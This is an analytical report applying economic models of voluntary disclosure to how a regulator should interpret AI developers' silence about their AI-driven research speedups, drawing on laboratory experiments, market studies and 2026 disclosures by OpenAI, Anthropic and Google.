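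A developer that withholds its figure has an even chance of either estimate, and the two average 2.47x. This average is the new cutoff, up from 2.33x, so developers with figures between 2.33x and 2.47x now publish. The risk of exposure outweighs the benefit of better concealment, and Ebert and Schneider prove that this holds for a large set of distributions.

They also find that the result reverses if the regulator might discover the figure itself. If the regulator catches a developer withholding a figure of 2.3x, it assigns the developer 2.3x, just as it would have if the developer had published, so the developer is no worse off. If the developer isn't caught, it benefits because silence now looks more innocent. With a 50% chance of discovery, the cutoff falls to 2.23x, and the share of developers with a figure that withhold it rises from 33% to 39%.

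Ebert and Schneider are concerned with voluntary disclosure, but a regulator should care about everything it learns. In this example, it sees the figures of the 61% that publish and discovers half of the rest, for a total of about 81%. If it had no way to discover figures, it would have seen 67%. So leaks of the figure itself can leave the regulator better informed even though they make developers less willing to publish. Leaks that reveal only that a figure exists have the added advantage of making developers more willing to publish.

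Outside evidence can also lead a developer to reveal that it had been withholding a figure. Jung and Kwon describe managers who respond to independent bad news by publishing information they had withheld, which shows that things are not as bad as investors fear.

Suppose that, after the 200 developers have made their choices, a credible outside source shows which of the 100 silent ones are faster than 2x. There are 75 of them, 50 with a figure and 25 without, and they average 2.61x. A developer with a figure of 2.5x stayed silent when the regulator would estimate its speedup at 2.33x, but would rather publish than be estimated at 2.61x. Developers keep publishing until the cutoff above which they withhold settles at 2.67x. By then half of the 50 withholders have published, so the regulator knows that those 25 had figures all along.

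Acharya and colleagues find that the effect of outside news depends on when it arrives. If it arrives before a developer has had a chance to publish, it doesn't change how likely the developer is to publish. The news makes the developer look faster, which would encourage it to publish a given figure, but it also means the figure is likely to be higher, and the two effects cancel out. News that arrives after a period of silence can trigger disclosure, as in the example. A developer that expects news also has a reason to wait, because it cannot take back a published figure, and the news might make it look slower than the figure would.

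### Developers that want some regulation

All of this assumes that a developer prefers a lower estimate however fast its research is moving. But a developer whose research had become three times as fast might itself think that light rules were dangerous. Hummel and colleagues found that when the two sides' interests are more closely aligned, the sender (here, the developer) withholds moderately bad news but discloses extremely bad news.

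Suppose each developer wants rules suited to a company whose speedup is 0.2x lower than its own. A developer at 2.3x wants the rules for 2.1x, and one at 3x wants the rules for 2.8x. If three-quarters of developers have a figure, the regulator estimates a silent developer's speedup at 2.12x. That is close to what the developer at 2.3x wants, so it stays silent. The developer at 3x would find rules for 2.12x much too loose, so it publishes its figure and accepts the rules for 3x, which it finds slightly too strict. Only developers between 2.12x and 2.52x withhold their figures.

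In that case, a silent developer that has a figure is never among the fastest. If developers always want lighter rules, however, the fastest are the ones that withhold their figures. A regulator that misjudges what developers want could therefore draw the wrong conclusion from silence, even if it knew exactly how many of them had a figure.

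## What experiments and markets show about silence

Silence can protect a developer for two reasons. The regulator may reason correctly but be unable to tell which developers have a figure, as in Dye's model. This is a *sender-side failure* of unraveling, because the doubt is about what developers know. A *receiver-side failure* occurs when the audience is not sceptical enough, like the regulator that stops at the first round and keeps treating silence as 2x.

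Both failures look the same from outside, since some parties disclose and others don't. We can tell them apart only if we know what the silent parties withheld and what the audience assumed about those parties. Market data seldom include either, but an experimenter can record both.

### A game in which every sender knows

Jin and colleagues designed an experiment in which anyone who stayed silent had information and could have disclosed it. At a Harvard Business School laboratory, 324 people, mostly undergraduates, played 45 rounds of a game in changing pairs. In each round, a computer drew a whole number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and showed it to one player, the sender. The sender could report the number truthfully or stay silent, and the other player, the receiver, then guessed it. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was closer to the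 truth. Receivers knew that a silent sender had seen the number and chosen not to report it. If the unraveling argument holds, every sender with a 2 or more should report it, and receivers should guess 1 whenever they hear nothing.

| Number drawn | Senders who reported it, no feedback | Share of all silences, no feedback | Senders who reported it, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 49% | 11% |
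| 2 | 42% | 35% | 50% |
| 3 | 82% | 11% | 85% |
| 4 | 94% | 3% | 96% |
| 5 | 97% | 2% | 95% |

The columns without feedback cover the 114 people who kept the same role throughout and never learned the numbers that senders withheld. Senders in this group almost always disclosed good news but usually withheld a 2. The withheld numbers averaged 1.73, but receivers' guesses averaged 2.24, so a sender with a 2 earned more by staying silent.

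On the 1x to 3x scale of the earlier examples, with 3x as the worst news, a silent sender would be at 3x under the unraveling argument. Silent senders in the experiment averaged 2.63x, and receivers estimated them at 2.38x. The receivers were somewhat sceptical, since their estimate was about three-fifths of the way from 2x, the average for all senders, to the true 2.63x.

Receivers in this group seem to have erred because they misjudged how senders behave. After the last round, they estimated that senders had reported 27% of the 2s, when the true rate was 42%. They also underestimated how often senders reported a 3. They therefore imagined too many 2s and 3s among the silent senders and too few 1s. Senders understood receivers much better and predicted their average guess almost exactly.

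When participants played once more for ten times the money, receivers still lost about 9% of the best payoff they could have expected, compared with 10.5% before. In a version with ten numbers and 84 new participants, receivers again guessed too high when senders stayed silent. Their guesses averaged 3.42, while the silent senders' numbers averaged 2.62.

The receivers should not necessarily have guessed 1, because many of the silent senders had something better. Under the game's payoff formula, the best fixed guess for the silences in the table was 1.5, which would have lost a receiver about 15 points per silence compared with guessing perfectly. Always assuming the worst by guessing 1 was too harsh and would have lost about 18 points, which is still fewer than the roughly 23 lost by always making the overly trusting guess of 2.5.

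### What feedback changed

Another 90 people learned the true number after every round. In the last 15 rounds, they guessed 1.50 on average for silent senders, whose numbers averaged 1.46, so they had almost stopped overestimating. Senders adapted to the more accurate guesses, and in the last five rounds they reported two-thirds of their 2s and all of their 3s.

Practice helped much less without feedback. In the group with fixed roles, receivers overestimated silent senders' numbers by 0.51 in the first 15 rounds and by 0.59 in the last 15. A third group of 120 people switched between roles, still without feedback, and overestimated by about as much overall. Many people who sensibly hid low numbers as senders didn't suspect others of doing the same when they were receivers.

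After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues also showed the two groups that switched roles how often senders had reported each number, which was enough to work out the average withheld number. The guesses for silent senders did not fall in the next five rounds. Five rounds is a short test, but the result suggests that general knowledge about disclosure may help an audience less than finding out, case by case, that it guessed wrong.

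Other laboratory experiments have found more unraveling. Jin and colleagues report that Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989) ran auctions in which sellers could reveal or conceal an asset's quality, and both the quality of the concealed assets and the prices buyers paid for them unraveled. Jin and colleagues consider auctions a less direct test because bidding can introduce its own biases. Still, the auctions suggest that audiences can learn to punish silence under some conditions.

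### Salad dressing, restaurants and films

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a survey of the field, concludes that unraveling often does not occur in practice. The best-known example is salad dressing. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) used supermarket scanner data from before and after a US law made nutrition labels compulsory on most foods. Before the law, every low-fat dressing carried a label and most of the fattier ones did not. Unraveling had therefore started but was far from complete, because the unlabelled dressings still varied widely in fat content. Once labels were compulsory, sales of the fattest dressings fell significantly.

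That loss does not prove that shoppers had been naive. Even if they had correctly judged the average fat content of unlabelled dressings, the fattest would still have lost sales when a label showed that they were worse than that average. It is harder to explain why manufacturers left moderately fatty dressings unlabelled. A manufacturer can easily find out how much fat is in its own product, so it could not plausibly claim not to know, and the leanest of the unlabelled dressings should have sold better with a label. The reason could be that shoppers were not sceptical enough of unlabelled dressings, or that many shoppers never read labels or like fat.

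Restaurant hygiene gives more mixed evidence. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began issuing grade cards to the restaurants it inspected. Some cities in the county made restaurants display the card, while others left display voluntary for several months. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie compared the two regimes using inspection and sales tax records for 13,544 restaurants. An A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B, whereas revenue had not responded to hygiene scores before the cards. The cards also led restaurants to improve their hygiene, and the improvement differed only slightly between compulsory and voluntary display.

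We would expect this if unraveling made the law unnecessary. However, Jin and Leslie caution that restaurants in the voluntary cities probably expected the cards to become mandatory soon. Almost all the cities had made them mandatory by the end of 1998, so a restaurant had reason to clean its kitchen even if diners weren't suspicious of a missing card.

The same records show how fast the knowledge probability can change. In the first quarter of 1998, restaurants had no card to display about 85% of the time, because most were still waiting for their first graded inspection. By the fourth quarter, that figure had fallen to 4%. A missing card was therefore little reason for suspicion in January, but by December a diner in a city with voluntary display could be almost certain that the owner had a card and had chosen not to show it.

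Maricopa County, Arizona, adopted voluntary grade cards for restaurants in 2011. *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, found that restaurants there posted their grades online after only 58% of inspections. Restaurants with worse grades generally posted less often, as expected, but among those with an A, the cleaner ones posted less often than the rest. Bederson and colleagues think the best restaurants were *countersignaling*, or staying silent to show they had no need to boast.

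Harbaugh and To (2017) explain in *False Modesty* why those with good news may stay silent. If diners already hear good things about the best restaurants, displaying an A may suggest that a restaurant is worried about its reputation. Harbaugh and To also found a similar pattern among economists with doctorates at universities in one US state. At universities with doctoral programmes, 5% used a title such as "Dr." in their voicemail greeting, compared with 27% at other universities. An audience that assumed the worst about anyone who stayed silent would badly misjudge the people with the best news.

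Countersignaling relies on coarse categories. An A covers both spotless and merely clean restaurants, so a restaurant that displays it may be near the bottom of the range. Similarly, a developer that proves only that its speedup is below 2x might appear to be close to 2x, and one the regulator already believes to be slow could prefer to say nothing. Publishing an exact figure avoids this problem. Harbaugh and To show that when the categories are fine enough, full disclosure is again the only equilibrium.

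Films are a clearer case of receivers failing to infer enough from silence. Studios sometimes keep a film from critics until its release. A studio has always seen its own film, so its silence cannot come from not knowing the film's quality. Jin and colleagues report that Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) found in *To Review or Not to Review?* that studios withheld their lower-quality films from critics, and that audiences did not fully infer the lower quality. Filmgoers may also fail to notice that there are no reviews, whereas receivers in the laboratory saw a blank space on the screen and knew that the sender had declined to report.

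### Estimating how many silent managers know something

Company earnings forecasts, Dye's own example, are a better place to look for failures on the sender's side. Researchers cannot count withheld forecasts, but they can choose a model of how managers behave and use the published forecasts to estimate how often managers had information and how often they concealed it.

In *How often do managers withhold information?*, Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic (2020) applied a version of Dye's model to managers' annual forecasts. In their version, a manager who has information one year is more likely to have it the next. They estimated that something other than strategy prevented disclosure 35% of the time, and that managers who had information withheld it 17% of the time.

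At these rates, the manager cannot disclose in 35 of every 100 cases. In the other 65, the manager has information, and publishes it in 54 and withholds it in 11. That makes 46 silent managers, of whom 11, or 24%, are hiding something, which matches the published estimate. An investor who assumed that every silent manager had bad news would be wrong about three-quarters of them.

The 35% includes obstacles to disclosure other than ignorance. Marinovic's *How Often Do Managers Withhold Information?*, an earlier paper, describes the obstacle as any outside reason why a manager "cannot or is not willing to disclose". For an AI developer, such reasons would include a contract that forbids publication and a speedup that nobody has measured.

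These estimates depend heavily on the model. In the simple version of Dye's model, with values evenly spread, if 46% of managers were silent, 54% of those silent managers would be hiding something, more than double the published estimate. Bertomeu, Marinovic and colleagues (2022), in *The dynamics of concealment*, used a model in which managers build reputations over time, and concluded that firms conceal information about 40% of the time. They also estimated that concealment raises the market's uncertainty by just under 8%, compared with the 2020 paper's estimate of 3% for uncertainty about earnings. Applying any of these percentages to AI developers would be unwise.

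We cannot use a model like Dye's to test whether investors are sceptical enough, because it assumes that they are. If real investors were too trusting, managers would withhold more, and anyone using the model would have to attribute the extra silence to something else.

### What carries over to a regulator

Unlike a student in a laboratory or a shopper choosing salad dressing, a regulator of AI developers is an expert. In field experiments with traders of collectible sports cards, Jin, Kato and List (*That's News to Me*) found that grades from the first professional grading company gave inexperienced traders new information but added little to what experienced dealers knew. Presumably a dealer can judge a card's condition by looking at it. A regulator cannot inspect a developer's speedup that way, so its expertise is more useful for judging what the developer is likely to have measured. That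 reduces the scope for sender-side failure.

Expertise doesn't guarantee that a government will notice an omission, even in medicines, which are among the most closely regulated products. Marinovic and Varas (2016) describe how the drug company GSK concealed two internal studies of its diabetes drug Avandia until someone tipped off the government. We know about this case only because the concealment failed, so we can't use it to estimate how often regulators notice on their own that a company is withholding something.

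A regulator also deals with the same developers year after year. If one of them publishes a staff survey in spring and nothing in autumn, the regulator can be fairly sure the developer could have repeated the survey, and can be more suspicious of its silence than of silence from a developer that has never published one. But developers can anticipate this. Jin and colleagues cite Grubb (2011), in which a firm withholds even good news because publishing it would make later silence harder to explain. Repeated contact could therefore make silence more informative but also make developers reluctant to start publishing.

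Unlike the receivers in the laboratory, a regulator can ask questions. If it can punish false answers, it can address the sender-side problem directly by asking a developer whether it has a speedup figure. But asking does not help a regulator that is too trusting. The laboratory receivers knew that every sender had a number, and they still overestimated the numbers that silent senders withheld.

The laboratory results on feedback are the most worrying. Dranove and Jin note that buyers learn little from experience when they buy something rarely, such as heart surgery, and that they may be unable to tell whether a bad outcome was the seller's fault. A regulator would face both difficulties. It sees few cases of silence, and even if a dangerous capability appears sooner than expected, it may be unable to tell whether a silent developer's research was faster than it had assumed.

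Participants who received feedback saw an average of 15 silences each, counting both roles, and learned the true number every time. If two developers stayed silent every six months, a regulator would need almost four years to see that many, and it would learn as much only if it eventually found out each hidden figure. By then, the developers' research and their reasons for silence could have changed a great deal.

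Unlike the students, who relied on their own judgement, a regulator can write down its assumptions about which developers have a figure and how speedups vary, calculate what silence implies, and have other people check the result. None of these experiments tested this approach. It might well prevent the receivers' mistake, although an agency could also make its assumptions too generous and never discover the error.

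Even a perfectly sceptical regulator would have trouble when there are only a few developers. An investor with shares in hundreds of companies can tolerate being wrong about individual managers if the errors cancel out, but with so few developers they often won't. In the earlier example where three-quarters of developers have a figure, half of the silent ones are hiding one, and the regulator estimates every silent developer's speedup at 2.33x. If exactly two developers are silent, there is a one-in-four chance that both are hiding figures above 2.33x and the regulator underestimates both.

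## What AI developers know about their own speedup

In the examples so far, a developer either had a speedup figure or did not, and the regulator assumed every developer was equally likely to have one. Real developers hold many kinds of data about their research, and "we do not know" is much easier to believe about some than others. No company could plausibly claim not to know how much computing power its AI agents use, but it may honestly have little idea how much slower its research would be without them.

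### What a developer records anyway

OpenAI's post of 6 September 2026 contains both sorts of evidence. The writer Ramez Naam describes it in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* as the first data this detailed from inside an AI company.

Many of the post's figures are by-products of running the company. A developer that divides chips among many agents has to track how much they use. So OpenAI could report that there were 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and what the agents' work would have cost at the prices it charges customers. By mid-August, the median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of agent work a day at those prices, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000.

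OpenAI's records of computing power are even more detailed. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted where researchers could run its Astra model, after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. A company that can track its computing power this precisely from week to week could not credibly tell a regulator that it has no data on how its research uses that power.

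Developers can hold such data for a long time before outsiders see any of it. OpenAI has counted experiments per researcher since January 2025 but published the trend only 20 months later. It also held measurements of *perplexity*, roughly how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the decision to publish the measurements "took some consideration" because they give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

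The probability *p* that a developer has figures like these is close to 1, so a silent developer can't rely much on the regulator doubting that it has them. Rivalry better explains its silence, since even a few percentages can reveal a lot to competitors. A competitor can work out from the August figures that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in the training work that OpenAI analysed.

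The logs have gaps. OpenAI warns that its usage figures cover most but not all agent use, because the tools change quickly. A developer whose researchers use another company's agents may also have a less complete record of what those agents did. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* mentions a Business Insider report that some staff at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, may use Anthropic's coding agent. Google would presumably still be billed for that use.

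### Data without an agreed reading

A developer with complete logs can still truthfully say it doesn't know its speedup. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, the amount of code shipped per active contributor at OpenAI has risen several-fold since before 2025. OpenAI says such counts of code are easy to gather but hard to interpret.

OpenAI's capability index suggests a much smaller change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian article on OpenAI's November update, reports that the company's best models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch AI's index. Epoch's own estimate for progress since late 2024 was 14 points a year. The ratio of the two rates gives a speedup of about 1.17x, though treating them as comparable is generous because they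 cover different models and overlapping periods. Progress could be only 17% faster even if developers are producing several times as much code.

OpenAI thinks task success rates could be more useful than counts of code, but says they are complex to develop and validate. In its November update, OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

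The overall success rate therefore depends on which tasks researchers delegate. Suppose they delegate equal numbers of monitoring tasks and serving-code tasks, and agents succeed 52% of the time. The agents then improve by five percentage points at both kinds of task. Researchers trust them more and now delegate three serving-code tasks for every monitoring task. The overall success rate falls to about 44%, because agents still succeed less often at serving-code tasks.

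The definition of success matters too, as the comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic showed. METR gave an AI agent a small set of real software tasks (*Progress Report*, 2025). The agent's code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed human review.

Staff surveys leave even more room for interpretation. OpenAI asked members of its research staff (101 people, according to the Russian article) what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power. If six people with agents can do the work of ten without them, agents make each person 1.7 times as productive. By the same reasoning, the answer about computing power suggests that agents make each chip 1.4 times as productive.

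Neither number is the speedup of the research as a whole, which needs both people and chips. A common simplification in economics is to assume that doubling both inputs doubles the pace:

pace = *g* × staffᵃ × computing power¹⁻ᵃ,

where *g* is the speedup from agents and equals 1 without them. If the team is indifferent to either trade, then keeping the agents and losing 40% of the staff leaves it at the pace it would have without agents, and so does keeping them and losing 30% of the computing power. That means 0.6ᵃ must equal 0.7¹⁻ᵃ, which gives *a* ≈ 0.41 and a speedup of about 1.2x. So the same two answers can support 1.2x, 1.4x or 1.7x, depending on the reading. They may also understate the effect of AI as a whole, because a team that loses frontier agents might still have weaker ones.

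If a developer says "we do not know our speedup", a regulator can accept the answer and still ask for the developer's records. A developer with no data has nothing to withhold, but one that has logs and no agreed way to interpret them could still hand over the logs, even though it may have no speedup figure to publish. An outsider can check logs more easily than an estimate.

Some developers have gone further and produced an estimate. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic reported a speedup of at least 1.5x in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. A developer that has produced an estimate can argue about the margin of error, but it can no longer claim to have no idea how large its speedup is. OpenAI did not give an estimate in its September post. It reported a broad impression among staff that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research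 progress", which is closer to the research director's confident hunch.

### Research with and without AI

The AI-attributable speedup is the hardest figure to obtain because it requires a comparison with research done without AI. METR compared work with and without AI in its early-2025 randomised trial of experienced open-source developers working on their own software. Their tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed that AI was making them faster. This is a speedup of 1/1.19, or 0.84x. If METR had relied on the developers' impressions, it would have got the direction of the effect wrong as well as its size.

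METR called its trial result a snapshot of early-2025 AI in a specific setting. By November 2026, it judged that AI was probably responsible for most of the near-doubling in Anthropic's pace. But the trial still gives good reason to doubt that skilled people can tell how much AI affects their own speed, and a developer's leadership may have little evidence except what such people report.

METR had a similar objection to a staff survey at Anthropic. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and concluded that the survey results Anthropic cited provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the sample size and the coarseness and framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get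 accurate answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one employee's missing answer as a "no" in its summary.

If METR had had only the report, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. Drawing an inference from that silence seems reasonable because Anthropic had released the model, and many users would have been happy to announce such a result. A regulator couldn't reason the same way about a model that only the developer's own staff can use.

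A developer could run a trial like METR's on its own researchers, but it would have to take agents away from some of them. OpenAI's survey gives a rough idea of how much work would be lost. If losing agents is as bad as losing 40% of the team, then a team of ten that went without them for three months would lose as much work as if it had lost four people for three months, or one person for a year. A large developer could accept that loss on several teams if it badly wanted the answer.

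Even so, the trial could miss part of the effect, because teams without agents would still benefit from what agents do for everyone else. At OpenAI, several teams held sessions to help researchers with failing experiments, and attendance fell in 2026. OpenAI connects the fall with agents' skill at troubleshooting. One team has stopped holding the sessions and works on improving its systems instead. Those improvements would also help a team without agents, so a comparison between teams would understate how much the company gains from AI.

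A developer would lose less by giving each new model to some teams a month before the others. But this would measure only the gain from one model to the next, and a regulator wants to know the gain from AI as a whole.

The remaining option is to compare the developer's pace before and after its researchers adopted agents. OpenAI has a reasonable baseline, because it began counting experiments in January 2025 and its median researcher still made only modest use of agents at the start of 2026. It would have to estimate how many of the extra experiments its additional chips would have made possible without agents. A developer that began counting only after its staff adopted agents lacks this baseline, so its claim not to know its speedup is more credible.

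The table gives rough values of *p* for large AI developers in late 2026, judged from how much work each figure takes to produce. Nobody has measured these values. The last column applies the earlier formula, 1 − √(1 − *p*), and assumes that developers stay silent only because they have no figure or don't want to look fast.

| Figure | What a developer needs to produce it | *p* (judgement) | Share of silent developers hiding one |
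|---|---|---|---|
| Agent hours, spending or computing power | Records it already keeps | 0.99 | 90% |
| Share of code written by AI, experiments per researcher or growth on a capability index | Existing records or test scores, and a rule for counting | 0.95 | 78% |
| Task success rates or a staff survey | A deliberate but fairly cheap study | 0.8 | 55% |
| Estimate of the AI-attributable speedup | A model of how fast research would go without AI | 0.5 | 29% |
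| Controlled trial on its own researchers | Teams that give up their agents | 0.1 | 5% |

A regulator again learns least from the absence of the figures it would most like to have. A developer can also choose a low *p*, as did the sellers who decided not to test their products. But it could not easily excuse having no staff survey, since it could run one within weeks.

### When rivals publish

The values in the table should change as developers publish more. If one company publishes a figure, the regulator learns that a company of that kind can produce one, and a competitor's claim to have no similar figure becomes less credible. Dye and Sridhar (1995) developed this argument for firms in the same industry.

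Suppose the regulator doesn't know whether speedup is easy or hard to measure, and considers the two equally likely. If it is easy, each developer has a 90% chance of holding a figure, and if it is hard, a 30% chance. At first *p* is 0.6, halfway between the two. Then a rival publishes. That is three times as likely if measurement is easy, so the odds that it is easy rise from 1:1 to 3:1. For a developer that is still silent, *p* becomes

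0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75.

Each further publication triples the odds. The cutoffs below come from the earlier formula, assuming speedups are independent and uniformly distributed between 1x and 3x.

| Rivals that have published | *p* for a silent developer (illustrative) | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 2.23x |
| 1 | 0.75 | 2.33x |
| 2 | 0.84 | 2.43x |
| 3 | 0.88 | 2.48x |

A developer with a figure of 2.3x could safely stay silent until a rival published, but then it does better to publish too. Each further publication raises *p* by less, because *p* cannot exceed the 90% that applies when measurement is easy. A regulator that restricts only developers at 2.5x or more cannot act on silence until *p* is at least 8/9 (about 0.89), and three publishing rivals do not quite raise it that far.

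Rivals' publications can also make measurement easier. OpenAI described its methods in an appendix and sorted its agents' work using Epoch AI's published classification of AI research, which other developers could use too. It said it wanted to encourage a norm of disclosure and shared standards of measurement. But OpenAI also calls research acceleration a significant focus across the company. If it has figures because it invested unusually heavily in measurement, the regulator can infer less from them about what figures its competitors have.

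Google gives some support to the argument. It had published the share of its new code written by AI well before OpenAI's September post. The Decoder gives 25% for October 2024, 50% for autumn 2025 and 75% for April 2026. Within weeks of OpenAI's post, Google then published a chart of task success rates with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam says the chart was very similar to OpenAI's, although it covered only one period and so showed no trend. After adjusting OpenAI's result upwards, he calculates that agents reach an 80% success rate on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. We can't tell whether Google published the chart because OpenAI had published one, but a second large developer clearly had comparable data.

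The report that accompanied Argon also contained a more precise figure about Google's code. Only 11.9% of code changes in September 2026 involved very little human intervention, according to the Turkish site Tamindir's *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı* (2026). To produce this figure, Google must record or estimate how much people contribute to each change. A rival that publishes only the share of code written by AI might well have similar records.

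Google has taken a position on the speedup of its research as a whole without giving a number. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though some components are becoming automated. The following month, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that advances in AI self-improvement had helped speed up model development, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026).

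The two statements may be compatible. Research could have sped up between the report and the interview, or Kavukcuoglu may have meant an acceleration too small for the report to call significant. Either way, Google would struggle to tell a regulator that it has no view of its speedup. Whoever judged the acceleration not significant must have had at least a rough idea of its size and of how large it would have to be to count as significant. A regulator could reasonably ask Google for both the estimate and the threshold.

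*Gemini entwickelt sich jetzt selbst* (2026), a post on the German blog GoogleWatchBlog, reports Kavukcuoglu as saying that AI agents directly control part of the computing power set aside for Gemini and use it to run experiments on their own. The post gives no figure for this share but says that it is due to grow. Google must know the figure, so if it declined to tell a regulator, ignorance could not be the reason.

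The same reasoning applies to other large developers, such as Meta and xAI. OpenAI and Google have both published task success rates, so Meta or xAI would need a good explanation if it claimed to have no data to calculate its own. For example, it might have deleted the records of its agents' sessions, or its researchers might rely on outside tools that don't provide them. But neither OpenAI nor Google has published a trial comparing its own research with and without AI, so their disclosures give a regulator little reason to doubt Meta or xAI if they say they have never run one.

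## Choosing which speedup figure to publish

A developer with several speedup figures can publish the ones that suit it and stay silent about the rest, without publishing anything false. Economists call this *selective disclosure*.

A developer choosing which speedup figure to publish is like the salesman in Milgrom's model, who picks which facts about his product to report. Even a sceptical buyer needs some idea of what a full report would contain to judge what the salesman has left out.

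### One figure out of four

Suppose a developer has four independent indicators of its speedup, each equally likely to lie anywhere from 1x to 3x, and the regulator wants to know their average. Four random points divide a range, on average, into five equal gaps, which here are 0.4x each. The expected values of the indicators, from lowest to highest, are therefore 1.4x, 1.8x, 2.2x and 2.6x. A developer that wants light regulation can publish the lowest, and one that wants to attract investors can publish the highest. Neither has lied, but their figures differ by 1.2x on average.

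A regulator that knows there are four indicators can correct for this. If it sees 1.4x and assumes this is the lowest, the other three must lie between 1.4x and 3x, so they average 2.2x. The average of all four is then

(1.4 + 3 × 2.2) / 4 = 2,

which is what the regulator would have assumed if it had seen nothing. A published figure of 2x would be bad news, because the other three would average 2.5x and all four about 2.4x.

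The correction assumes that something limits the developer to one figure, such as a fear that each further figure would help rivals. If publishing had no drawbacks for the developer, the regulator could assume 3x for every missing indicator, and the developer would publish all four, as the unraveling argument predicts.

The correction is much less reliable if the regulator doesn't know how many indicators there are. Suppose half of all developers have one indicator, the other half have four, and each publishes only its lowest. A figure of about 1.4x is roughly twice as common among developers with four. A regulator that sees 1.4x should therefore think it twice as likely that the developer has three more indicators as that it has none, and estimate

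(1 × 1.4 + 2 × 2) / 3 = 1.8x.

That is too high for the developer with one indicator, whose average really is 1.4x, and on average too low for the developer with four. This is another form of Dye's problem, because the better-informed developer again hides among the less informed, although this time every developer has published something.

Shin developed this idea for company managers. *News Management and the Value of Firms* (1994) considers managers when investors are unsure how much the managers know. In *Disclosures and Asset Returns* (2003), a firm has several projects that each succeed or fail, and its manager knows only some of the results. The manager reports the successes he knows about and withholds the failures. Shin calls this a *sanitization strategy*.

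For a developer, the equivalent is to publish slow results and withhold fast ones. Suppose there are four possible tests of its research, each equally likely to come out slow or fast, and each with an 80% chance of having been run. The developer publishes two slow results and nothing else. Out of every ten tests, developers like this one publish four slow results, withhold four fast ones and fail to run two, one of which would have come out fast. Five of the six missing results therefore are, or would have been, fast, so the regulator should assume a five in six chance of this for each of the developer's two missing results. A trusting regulator would assume one in two, and an extremely sceptical one would assume that both were fast.

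The regulator is also less certain about developers that publish less, because every omission adds some doubt. These are the developers that look fastest. Shin similarly predicts that share prices vary more after a poor disclosure than after a good one.

A regulator might respond by restricting the developer's choice. *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure* (Fishman and Hagerty, 1990) studies senders who cannot disclose everything and finds that limiting their discretion can make disclosure more informative. Suppose the developer can publish one of four indicators, each independently and equally likely to read "slow" or "fast". If the developer wants to look slow and can choose freely, it will have a slow indicator to publish 15 times out of 16, so the regulator learns little from seeing one. If the regulator names the indicator in advance, the developer cannot pick a flattering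 one, but the regulator learns nothing about the other three.

The best rule in this example is to name two indicators and let the developer choose which one to publish. This removes 33% of the regulator's uncertainty (measured as variance) about how many of the four indicators are fast, compared with 27% under free choice and 25% with a single named indicator. The result depends on how coarse the indicators are. With exact figures spread evenly from 1x to 3x, free choice removes 50%, because the developer publishes the lowest figure and the regulator can infer that the others are at least as high. A single named indicator still removes 25%. But free choice has this advantage only if the regulator knows how many other figures there are.

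When a developer's research speeds up, most of its real indicators will probably rise, so it gains less by choosing among them than it would if they were independent. But real indicators measure different things, so they can be much further apart than 1x and 3x. In 2026, Anthropic published multiples ranging from about 1.5x to 52x.

### Anthropic's June figures

The June report contains at least eight of Anthropic's internal measurements. One is that Claude, its AI model, wrote over 80% of the lines merged into the company's codebase in May. Anthropic notes that its leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, but that estimate also counted scripts and experimental code. Anthropic measured the narrower quantity and published the lower figure, while The Decoder's headline used the higher one.

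Anthropic also reported that its engineers were merging about eight times as much code as before. It gives the baseline as 2024 in one place and as 2021–2025 in another. Output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and rose during 2025, so the two baselines match only if the second ends at the start of 2025, as Fortune (2026) described it. If the second baseline included all of 2025, and output that year averaged twice the 2024 level, an 8x increase over 2024 would be a 6.7x increase over the 2021–2025 average. Anthropic calls 8x "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

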